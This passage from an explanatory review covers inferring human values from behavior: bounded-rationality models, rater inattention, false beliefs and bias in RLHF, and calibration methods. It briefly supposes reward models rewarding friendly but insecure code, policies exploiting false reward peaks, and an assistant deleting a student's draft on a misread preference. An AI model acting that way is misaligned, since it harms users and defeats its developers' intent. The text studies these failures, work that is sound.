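The observer knows the maze, the reward and the way memories fade, and it sees everything the person sees and does. It has to infer θ and what the person remembers at each moment. An exact calculation is impractical because the number of possible memory histories grows with every step. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which keeps a limited set of guesses instead. Each guess about θ comes with its own set of guesses about what the person remembers. When the person acts, the filter does the following:

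1. It updates every guessed memory by adding the latest observation and randomly deleting memories of the object at the guessed rate θ.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what someone with that memory would believe about the object.
3. It calculates how likely someone with that belief and that θ would be to take the observed action.
4. It gives more weight to the guessed memories that made the action likely, and more weight to the values of θ whose guessed memories did well on average.

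Suppose the person looks at the object once, sets off and then turns back. The observer starts out thinking θ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and has ten guessed memories for each value. After the update, the object is missing from one of the ten memories at θ = 0.1 and from seven of the ten at θ = 0.7. If people who have forgotten turn back 90% of the time and people who remember do so 5% of the time, the average probability of turning back is 13.5% at θ = 0.1 and 64.5% at θ = 0.7. The observer is now 83% confident that θ is 0.7. The observer also reweights the guessed memories, so even if θ is only 0.1, there is now a 67% chance that the person has forgotten the object this time.

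Zhu and colleagues tested eleven values of θ from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the observer's estimate was off by less than 0.01 on average, and 90% of the initial error was gone by step 45. Different limits can lead to similar actions, so in a run where θ was 0.4, the observer also gave 0.6 substantial probability for a while. The simulated people followed exactly the model the observer used, and the true θ was always among the observer's candidates. The result therefore shows that the behavior contains enough information to identify θ if the model is right. Zhu and colleagues say their model of memory is probably too simple to describe real people.

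They also built a simulated assistant that could remind the person what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It learned not to intervene when people had good memories and to give reminders to moderately forgetful people. It relied more on direct instructions for the most forgetful people, who would forget a reminder immediately.

This assistant knew what the person wanted. If it hadn't, it would have had trouble interpreting somebody who walks to an arm without looking at the object. That person may have no memory and need directions, or they may not care which arm they reach.

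### What the observers already knew

Some researchers have done the reverse, fixing the mental limits in advance and inferring the goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan partway, act, and then plan again. In one of its games, a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. A shortsighted player may use up a key on the nearest door and never reach the gem they wanted. The observer considers many combinations of a gem and a partial plan, and extends a plan only when the player reaches its end.

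Eight people watched ten such games and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with this observer's and at 0.51 with those of a noisy-rational observer, which treated turning back as random error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on five human players. Three quarters of the way through each game, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem game, which had three possible gems, and 73% of the time in a word-building game with five possible words. These results are good given that nobody had fitted the planner's settings to the players. But poorly matched settings reduced accuracy, which fell from 73% to 53% in the gem game when simulated players gave up planning much sooner than the observer assumed.

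Felso and colleagues estimated people's planning costs from tasks where the experimenters set the payoffs. They recorded which payoffs people uncovered before choosing, so they could see what each person had considered as well as what they chose. Felso (2022) describes a later version of the method that separates the cost of mental effort in general from the cost of looking further into the future. In a dissertation on the same subject, Felso reports an experiment that deliberately changed people's planning costs. This is a useful check, since an estimate that didn't respond to such a change would not be measuring planning costs.

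| Study | What the person wants | Mental limit | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues, mazes | Inferred | Inferred | Simulated |
| Jacob and colleagues, colors | Known, except for the color meant | Inferred | Human |
| Jacob and colleagues, chess | Known | Inferred | Human |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Known | Inferred | Simulated |
| Zhu and colleagues | Known | Inferred | Simulated |
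| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Inferred from a short list | Assumed | Mostly simulated |
| Felso and colleagues | Known | Inferred | Human |

Only the maze test inferred both the strength of an agent's preferences and the agent's limits, and the agents in that test were simulated. None of these studies inferred both for people whose values were unknown, which an assistant would have to do.

### Too much effort or too little interest

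A person may ignore an option because considering it takes too much effort or because they don't expect to like it much. Take B's daily menu again, but let B's food be better than A's by v on half of all days and worse by v on the others. Checking the menu then improves the average lunch by v/2, and takes effort equivalent to a loss of c. A person who hasn't checked goes to A. If β = 1, the person checks with probability

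P(check) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v/2 − c)))

Mara doesn't much mind where she eats and finds checking fairly easy, with v = 1 and c = 0.9. Theo cares a lot about his lunch but finds checking a great effort, with v = 4 and c = 2.4. For both, v/2 − c is −0.4, so they check on 40% of days and eat at A on 80% of them. We couldn't tell them apart however many ordinary lunches we observed. Yet if an assistant sent them the menu every morning, their average lunch would be better than one at A by 0.5 for Mara and 2 for Theo.

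The observer can tell Mara and Theo apart only by changing something that affects them differently. The table shows how often each would check under three changes.

| Conditions | Mara | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 40% | 40% |
| A bonus of 2 for eating wherever the food is better that day | 65% | 65% |
| Each menu lasts three days, so one check serves three lunches | 65% | 97% |
| B's menu hangs at the office door, so checking takes no effort | 62% | 88% |

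The bonus raises the stakes by the same amount for both people, so it doesn't help. A menu that lasts three days multiplies the stakes, which raises them more for Theo because he had more at stake to begin with. Hanging the menu at the office door removes the effort without changing the stakes, which is also a bigger change for Theo. The maze with the two stars works the same way. The agent chose the orange star when it was easy to find, so the observer could attribute its later choice of the blue one to the difficulty of the search.

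Extra time can have the same effect as an easier task. If someone chooses differently when they aren't in a hurry, their hurried choices partly reflected a limit. How long someone takes to choose is also informative. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) cites evidence that including response times makes decision models' estimates more reliable, although its own method also holds the goal fixed.

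An observer can choose these changes deliberately. Bayesian experimental design means choosing the test expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty most, and *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies it to limits on planning. An observer trying to tell Mara from Theo would choose the three-day menu over the bonus.

The bonus becomes useful if β is unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves for a class of two-player games that an observer can usually recover both the rewards and the players' rationality if the overall scale of the rewards is known. If the observer assumes the wrong scale, the inferred rewards are still in the right proportions. A bonus of known size supplies a scale, because it shows how much a person's behavior changes for a given reward. The usual lunches,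 the bonus and the three-day menu give the observer three measurements from which to work out β, v and c.

This analysis assumes that people weigh the gain from checking against the effort. Someone who checks every Tuesday and Thursday out of habit also checks on 40% of days, but wouldn't respond to a three-day menu. An observer who changed only the menu would conclude that v is zero and that the person doesn't care what they eat. Offering the bonus as well would reveal the mistake, because the model with β = 1 predicts that anyone will check more often for a bonus, and this person wouldn't.

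Some evidence suggests that people do respond to such changes. He, Jain and Lieder (2022), in *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, found that people quickly adjust how much they plan to suit the costs and benefits of planning. Because they learn to do this from experience, an observer who recorded only the first few three-day menus might see too small a response and underestimate how much Theo cares about lunch.

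### What changing the stakes can prove

The lunch example relies on a particular formula for how people decide to check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents a more general test from economics, based on work by Caplin and Dean. The test checks whether any cost of information could explain a person's choices. The observer needs to know the situation behind each choice and how often the person takes each action in each situation. They also have to watch the person in at least two environments with different rewards but the same cost of information.

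The choices must meet two conditions. First, the person must not be able to do better by switching to another action, given what their choice reveals about what they knew. Second, swapping the person's attention between environments must not raise the total reward.

Suppose picking the better restaurant is worth 1 on ordinary days and 10 when an important client comes along. Someone picks correctly 70% of the time on ordinary days and 90% of the time with a client. Over one day of each kind, they earn 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.7. If they swapped their attention between the two days, they would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.9, which is less, so some cost of information could explain their choices. If they were instead right 90% of the time on ordinary days and 70% with a client, swapping would raise their total, and no cost of information could explain their choices.

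For the person who passes, the test also gives a range for the cost of the extra attention they give a client. It must be at least 0.2, or they would be as attentive on ordinary days, and at most 2, or the extra attention wouldn't be worthwhile even with a client.

These conclusions depend on knowing that the client lunches are worth ten times as much to the person. Krishnamurthy explains that an observer who knows either the rewards or the cost of information can infer the other. If the observer knows neither, the test "loses specificity", because many arbitrary combinations pass. The person who is careless with clients would pass if client lunches mattered less to them than ordinary ones. Any choices pass if the observer assumes that the person values every outcome equally and that information has no cost, which resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's account of a person with no values. Requiring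 choices to pass by a margin rules out that trivial case, but it doesn't identify the true combination.

Rawat and Rust describe a method of this kind, by Hoiles and colleagues, as recovering rewards and information costs at the same time. In Krishnamurthy's version, the observer recovers a set of combinations of rewards and costs that all explain the behavior equally well. To narrow the set, the observer needs outside knowledge of what the person values or how hard they find it to pay attention.

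### People who are still finding out what they like

So far, the person being observed has known what they like, even if they couldn't always act on it. But someone new to a neighborhood has to try the restaurants to find out which ones they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning what they like. Its results are purely theoretical.

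If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can count on learning at most which option is best. If the person always eats at A, the observer can't tell how much they would mind if A closed, just as with a perfectly rational person.

The observer can learn more if the person's choices settle into the noisy-rational pattern with a known β. Suppose someone splits their first 20 lunches evenly between A and B, then goes to A 80% of the time. If β = 1, the true reward gap is 1.39. An observer who ignores the learning and uses the whole record would estimate 0.62 after 40 lunches, 1.22 after 220 and 1.35 after 1,020. The early lunches become a smaller share of the record, so the estimate approaches the truth even if the observer doesn't know when the learning stopped.

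This result requires the person's own estimates to approach the truth, and mental limits can prevent that. If Theo tries B twice on bad days and then finds it too much effort to check the menu again, he may underrate B for years. His record would settle into a pattern that reflects those two lunches more than how much he would enjoy B's food.

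## When the evidence is people's ratings of AI answers

Developers of language models infer what people value by asking a person, called a rater, to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct poem on this subject, but a reader may well prefer one of the two.

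### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in three parts. First, raters compare answers. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to agree with the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In 2017, Paul Christiano, who posed the "easy goal inference problem", and his colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of short clips of Atari games and simulated robots.

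The second part uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the scores of two answers in place of the values of two lunches and β set to 1. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 60% of raters pick the first answer, its score should be higher than the second's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Some newer methods use the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model.

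According to that model, a rater's chance of picking the worse answer depends only on how close the two answers are in value. That is a strong assumption. Suppose a rater compares two 300-line computer programs, and one line in the second would let strangers read customers' data. The programs differ greatly in value, but a rater who has only five minutes may do little better than chance.

### Close in value or hard to tell apart

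Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, allows for this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next:

log odds of the first answer = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better the first answer is once a rater has taken in everything relevant, which is what the developer wants to know. The attention multiplier β is how much of that difference affects the rater's choice. The default η is a bias toward one answer regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or is longer. The formula has the same form as the rational-inattention model of lunch choices, except that η can also include effects of order and layout.

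A 60% preference now has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | True difference Δ | Attention β | Default η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are close in value | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| The first is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The first is worse, but raters like its length | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The Bradley–Terry model always assumes the first explanation. If the second is right, the reward model will give a serious flaw only a small penalty. Suppose raters easily notice a friendly tone and value it at 1. A language model trained on these scores would learn to produce a friendlier answer with the security flaw over a less friendly one without it, because the flaw appears to lower the score by only 0.4.

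More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help the developer choose between these explanations. Xing proves that for any values assigned to the answers, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the raters' choices exactly. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but it requires only an ordinary liking for long answers, not a strange planner that reverses people's wishes. If the developer can rule out defaults, the developer can tell from the choices which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much. Showing each pair in both orders would expose a habit of picking whichever answer comes first, but not a liking for length, because the same answer is longer in either order.

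Low attention also makes each rating less informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reducing β from 1 to 0.1 cuts the most information one rating can give about Δ to a hundredth. If β is zero, the ratings are coin tosses and give no information. For a given β, a rating is most informative when raters are evenly split, so it seems sensible to collect more ratings of such pairs, but even those ratings give little information if β is low.

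When the true difference between the two programs is 4 and β is 0.1, a developer needs at least 21 ratings to keep the chance of picking the wrong one to 5%. If someone pointed out the dangerous line to raters and β rose to 1, a single rating would be right 98% of the time. Xing therefore suggests helping raters notice differences they would otherwise miss, rather than just collecting more ratings.

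### How uneven attention reverses a ranking

The problems described so far distort the size of the difference between answers. When raters pay more attention to some pairs than others, the Bradley–Terry model can also rank answers in the wrong order, even if there are no defaults and the majority is right about every pair.

Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so raters can compare them line by line, with β = 1. A is laid out differently and is hard to compare with either. In Xing's example, with numbers filled in, the log odds are 0.2 for A over either B or C, and 1 for B over C. So 55% of raters prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 73% prefer B to C.

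With equal numbers of ratings for each pair, the best-fitting scores are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B scores highest, although most raters prefer A to B, because B has an easy comparison with C and A has no easy comparison. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B. Even unlimited ratings in the same proportions would produce the same ranking.

This kind of distortion leaves a trace. If every answer has a single score, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must cancel:

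(A over B) + (B over C) + (C over A) = 0

In the example they add up to 0.2 + 1 − 0.2 = 1. Xing looked for loops that don't add up to zero in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would rarely produce as much as 4.2% (p = 0.008).

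The effect is small, and attention may not be the cause. Visitors asked different questions and had different tastes, and pooling such votes can also produce cycles. The pattern was strongest for coding questions, which fits Xing's explanation, but the evidence within that group was weak (p = 0.088). It was absent for mathematical questions, where errors might also be hard to spot. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06.

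A lack of cycles wouldn't rule out bias either. If raters like long answers, a long answer gets the same bonus in every comparison, so the bonuses cancel around any loop of comparisons. The reward model would fit the votes perfectly and include the preference for length in its scores.

### What response time and gaze add

Developers could record more than a rater's choice. To see what else might be useful, Xing analyzed an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time judging which was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in every trial, whereas nobody knows the true difference between two AI answers.

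The same difference in angle affected the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the difference when its direction was included, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they were furthest apart. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little per choice but far more than the choice itself provides.

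Gaze behaved more like a default. For a given difference in angle, an extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real improvement. Looking longer may not have caused the choice, because people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to pick.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick choices in psychology, explains why response time is informative. Evidence builds up at an average rate v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold b in favor of one option or the other. Then

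log odds = 2bv and average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

A hasty rater with b = 0.5 and v = 0.4 and a patient one with b = 2 and v = 0.1 both pick the first answer 60% of the time, but the patient rater takes 16 times as long. A developer who records both choices and times can work out that evidence for the first answer builds up four times as fast for the hasty rater. If both raters see the answers equally clearly, the hasty one has the stronger preference.

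Xing suggests that response time could also distinguish near-ties from large differences that raters fail to detect. This seems too optimistic for hidden flaws, because raters accumulate evidence slowly both when two programs are almost equally good and when one has a dangerous line they can't find. In the experiment, slow choices indicated small differences because both bars were in plain view.

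Response time is more promising for a different problem, disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters prefer A by 1 and a fourth prefers B by 4. On average they prefer B by 0.25. But together they choose A 55% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices rates A higher by 0.21. This happens because a strong preference can't shift one person's choices much further than a moderate one. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that choices and response times together reveal the true average preference, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

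Their main proof assumes that all raters share the same threshold. If some raters are hastier than others, their quick answers look like strong preferences. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing people's speeds by ranking response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as the Bradley–Terry model to do equally well. Standard collections of ratings for language models don't yet include real response times.

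### What raters believe

Ratings can fail to reflect a rater's values because of false beliefs as well as inattention. A rater who studies both answers carefully may still prefer the worse one if they are mistaken about the facts.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this in a randomized experiment with 211 people, mostly students. Participants helped plan a route for Elfie, an elf who wants to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery near the holes. Elfie's goal was the same in both cases, and participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't learn from the results. They gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route to a better place, and putting obstacles in Elfie's way to force a new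 plan.

The warning about slippery ground shifted feedback towards the safer routes by about one standard deviation. Participants had also rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, so the researchers could estimate how much of the shift was due to this belief. They estimated a little over half when the pictures showed grass and a third when they showed ice. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single question missed, or a wish to do what the instructions seemed to call for. These estimates are less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the beliefs.

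A developer who knew the ground was stable and assumed everyone else knew it too would conclude from the detours that people like long walks. Changing the type of feedback wouldn't help much, since Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types. Something similar could happen with a language model. A rater who thinks antibiotics cure colds will prefer an answer that recommends them, and the reward model will learn to favor that advice, even though the rater wants to get well.

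Raters also have beliefs about the AI. A clip of a car heading for a narrow gap may look efficient to someone who thinks the car drives well, and reckless to someone who doesn't. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked whether people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the preferences they give, and what raters should ideally believe about the agent they are helping to train. Shaheen and colleagues cite this work as showing that such beliefs do affect the preferences people give.

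One response is to include the rater's beliefs in the behavior model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes this for AI systems whose behavior people can no longer fully evaluate, and works out which ambiguities about values would remain. The developer still has to find out what raters believe, and usually can't do so from their choices alone.

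### Ratings without a settled preference

All of these models assume that raters have preferences, which their ratings reveal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), first called *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argues that raters often have no such preferences. Survey researchers have known for sixty years that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

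The paper looks for signs of this in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated answers from language models, the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart for 20% of pairs of nearly identical exchanges. One person rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points for 36% of pairs of similar requests. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and a rating of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

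The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person scored the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that 25 showed no real opinion, as with the greeting, and 14 showed an opinion formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. These labels are the researchers' interpretations, and a careless rater could produce some of the same scores.

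Inconsistency would matter less if it were random, because it would average out. But in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency test may partly select for strictness. The paper leaves open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

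The paper concedes that a more elaborate noise model could describe these patterns, but such a model would make it harder to tell apart two cases that developers need to handle differently. Asking again wastes money if a rater has no opinion about a greeting, but if their opinion of a neutral answer depends on whether they are thinking about fairness or frankness, the developer has to decide which question to ask.

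### Discounting ratings that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to repair the ratings one at a time. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The training procedure then sets β for that comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

In their larger test, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of almost 1, one with D = 0.4 gets 0.5, and one with D = 0.6 gets about 0.0025. When the two answers start with equal scores, the choice with D = 0.6 separates their scores about 400 times less strongly than the choice with D = 0.2.

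Suppose three raters prefer a biased answer and one prefers the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the biased answer scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the judge assigns D = 0.6 to the three choices of the biased answer and D = 0.2 to the other choice, the best-fitting scores put the correct answer ahead by 5.6, so the judge's D values let one rater outweigh three.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. Each question had a known best answer, and the researchers simulated people's ratings by marking a biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases. The table shows how often the trained models then chose the best answer in the larger test, which covered 29 biases. Before this training, the same language model chose it 42.4% of the time.

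| Biased ratings for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The improvement is large and didn't significantly reduce accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness, but it depended on how well the judge detected each bias. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and by at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. The researchers had also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there.

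The β in this method is better thought of as a weight that the judge puts on each rating than as part of a model of how people choose. Such a model assigns probabilities to both possible choices before the person makes one, and they must add up to 100%. Here β depends on which answer the rater picked. With the scores from the example, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct answer a probability of 99.6% if the rater picks it, and the biased answer 49.7% if the rater picks that, which add up to 149.3%.

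The weights depend on a standard for what counts as bias. This is fairly harmless when people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because that violates the laws of probability. It is less harmless when a rater prefers the answer that advises a student to finish a degree after three unhappy years. The judge may call this the sunk cost fallacy, but the rater may think that people should finish what they start. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. Those experiments can show that people often make mistakes in a kind of situation, but not that this rater made one.

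The method also treats a systematic error as if it were an unreliable rating. Lowering β makes a biased choice count for less, which works as long as other raters choose correctly. If every rater had the same bias, the reward model would still learn the wrong answer, only more slowly. But an error in a known direction is informative, so a rater who always picks the worse answer is as useful as one who always picks the better answer, provided the developer knows which rater is which.

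*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses this by giving each rater a reliability that can be negative, so training can reverse a rater's choices instead of ignoring them. But as with a negative β for lunches, reversing all the rewards and all the reliabilities leaves the fit unchanged, and here it would train the AI to do the opposite of what the raters want. If many raters share the same rewards, assuming that they are right more often than wrong on the whole is enough to rule this out. That assumption fails for biases that most people share, such as the one about Linda.

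## Evidence that goes beyond observed choices

A developer can find out which raters tend to be wrong by asking them questions whose answers the developer already knows. Similarly, an observer can watch people pursue goals that the observer knows, learn how those goals turn into behavior, and use this to infer unknown goals from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that this still takes an assumption, but the observer can assume that people behave the same way in both settings instead of assuming that they are nearly rational.

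### Calibrating on known goals

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes the student is noisily rational can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. An observer who assumes the wrong bias, such as too much weight on immediate rewards, might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

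Shah and colleagues use a neural network as the behavior model. It takes a description of a task and a reward function, and outputs a policy. One version of their method works as follows:

1. On tasks where the observer knows the person's rewards, adjust the network until its policies match the person's.
2. On a new task, keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matches the person's.

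Another version does not need known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior. Both versions assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks.

The researchers tested these methods on simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some of the people were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half of them also chose noisily. The table's middle column shows the share of the possible reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, averaged over all the simulated people. The last column shows how often each method predicted an unbiased person's moves after the walls had moved.

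| How the observer modeled the person | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisy-rational choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted behavior best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. So Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises in practice as well as in theory.

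Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning people's biases was smaller than the loss from using a network to plan. For an unbiased person, an observer who replaced the network with an exact planning calculation got 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation assumed perfect choice, but it also did better than that network for every biased person whose choices contained no noise. Its share of the possible reward fell to 9% for a person who was noisy but otherwise unbiased.

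### Learning the map from behavior to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this loss by not modeling the planner at all. One part of their network reads recordings of a person's behavior on a task and condenses them into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a situation s, and predicts the reward there. Training minimizes the average of

(predicted reward(s, behavior) − true reward(s))²

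over many tasks with known rewards. The situations with reward labels don't have to appear in the recordings.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predicted reward approaches the average true reward among people who behaved as recorded. They also prove that maximizing this prediction does as well, on average, as the recorded behavior allows. The proof requires bounded rewards, a network that can represent the right answer, training that finds the best fit, labels that cover every situation a policy might reach, and some more technical conditions. The prediction approaches the average because the average minimizes squared error. Maximizing the average is the best an assistant can do because a policy's total reward is a sum, so the policy with the highest total under the average rewards also has the highest total on average across these people.

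Suppose some people in the training data ate at restaurant A on 80% of days. Three quarters of them valued A more than B by 2, and the rest went to A out of habit and valued B more by 1. The network would predict a gap of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 in favor of A. Ordering from A is the best policy when that record is all we know about someone, but it is wrong for one person in four. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network can tell the two groups apart.

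The prediction also depends on how common each group is. If 80% of the people with this record who later used the assistant were creatures of habit, the average gap would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, and the assistant should order from B. So the theorem requires both the same kinds of mistakes and the same distribution of values in training and in use.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only gestured by reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance and 1 is the goal, policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. The new method also came close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids.

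This approach can need many labels. When the demonstrations circled around a wrong position, the score on the same task was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labeled situations per task, but 0.02 with 80 training tasks and 100 labeled situations per task. Where the labels left gaps, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that the policy learned to exploit.

### Values that nobody can label

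In a simulation, researchers know the true rewards because they wrote them. With real people, they usually assign a goal, such as earning points in a game, and assume that people pursue their own goals the same way. Shah and colleagues call this kind of assumption strong, because people probably have different biases on different tasks.

Suppose researchers calibrate the observer with a game played by the person whom the smell from B's kitchen draws in on 60% of days. In the game, A and B are buttons that earn different numbers of points, and the person presses the higher-scoring button 95% of the time. The game has no food smells, so the temptation doesn't arise in it. The person eats only 32% of their lunches at A, and the calibrated observer would treat this as strong evidence that they prefer B. The researchers could add food smells to the game, but only if they already suspected that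 smells mattered.

Researchers could instead try to label people's own values. Schwarzer and colleagues describe estimating rewards from preferences or facial expressions as an open problem. If the labels came from what people say when they are calm, the network would learn to predict those statements, and treating them as the person's values would still be a normative assumption.

### Fitting the way a person decides

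An observer can also fit a model of how people decide without assuming that they decide well. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025), Cousins, Keswani and colleagues did this for people choosing which of two patients should get a donated kidney. In earlier interviews, people had described taking shortcuts with such choices. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. Others counted the points in each patient's favor and chose the patient with more.

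In place of rationality, Cousins and colleagues assume that a person's choices follow certain rules, or axioms:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
- How often the person picks X over Y, and Y over Z, determines how often they pick X over Z.
- For any patient, some other possible patient would produce any given split between 0 and 100%.
- The effect of changing two features of a patient follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

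A looser version of the last axiom lets some features change how much other features matter. For example, extra years of life might count only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues prove that anyone who follows the four axioms chooses according to

P(X over Y) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(Xᵢ) − hᵢ(Yᵢ)] )

Here Xᵢ is patient X's value on feature i, hᵢ is the person's own scoring rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve. If the person ignores a feature, hᵢ is flat. If they consider only whether a patient has any dependents, hᵢ for that feature jumps between zero and one dependent and then stays level.

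With the usual logistic curve for σ, this is the Bradley–Terry model with each patient's value built from their features. Under this model, someone who picks X over Y 70% of the time, and Y over Z 70% of the time, must pick X over Z 84% of the time. Xing's raters would break this rule because they found some pairs of answers harder to compare than others.

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person in two existing data sets, one with 15 people and one with 40. In both data sets, the models correctly predicted 90% of the choices held back for testing. Logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight per unit, correctly predicted 90% and 89%, so the models' more flexible scoring rules hardly improved predictions.

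The main advantage of these models is that people can read them. One participant's fitted rules gave a patient a large bonus for having any dependents and little more for having several. Extra years of life counted mainly for patients with no dependents, and past crimes had almost no effect. The researchers also simulated people with known rules, such as awarding a point for more than six years on the waiting list, and the fitted models recovered the thresholds.

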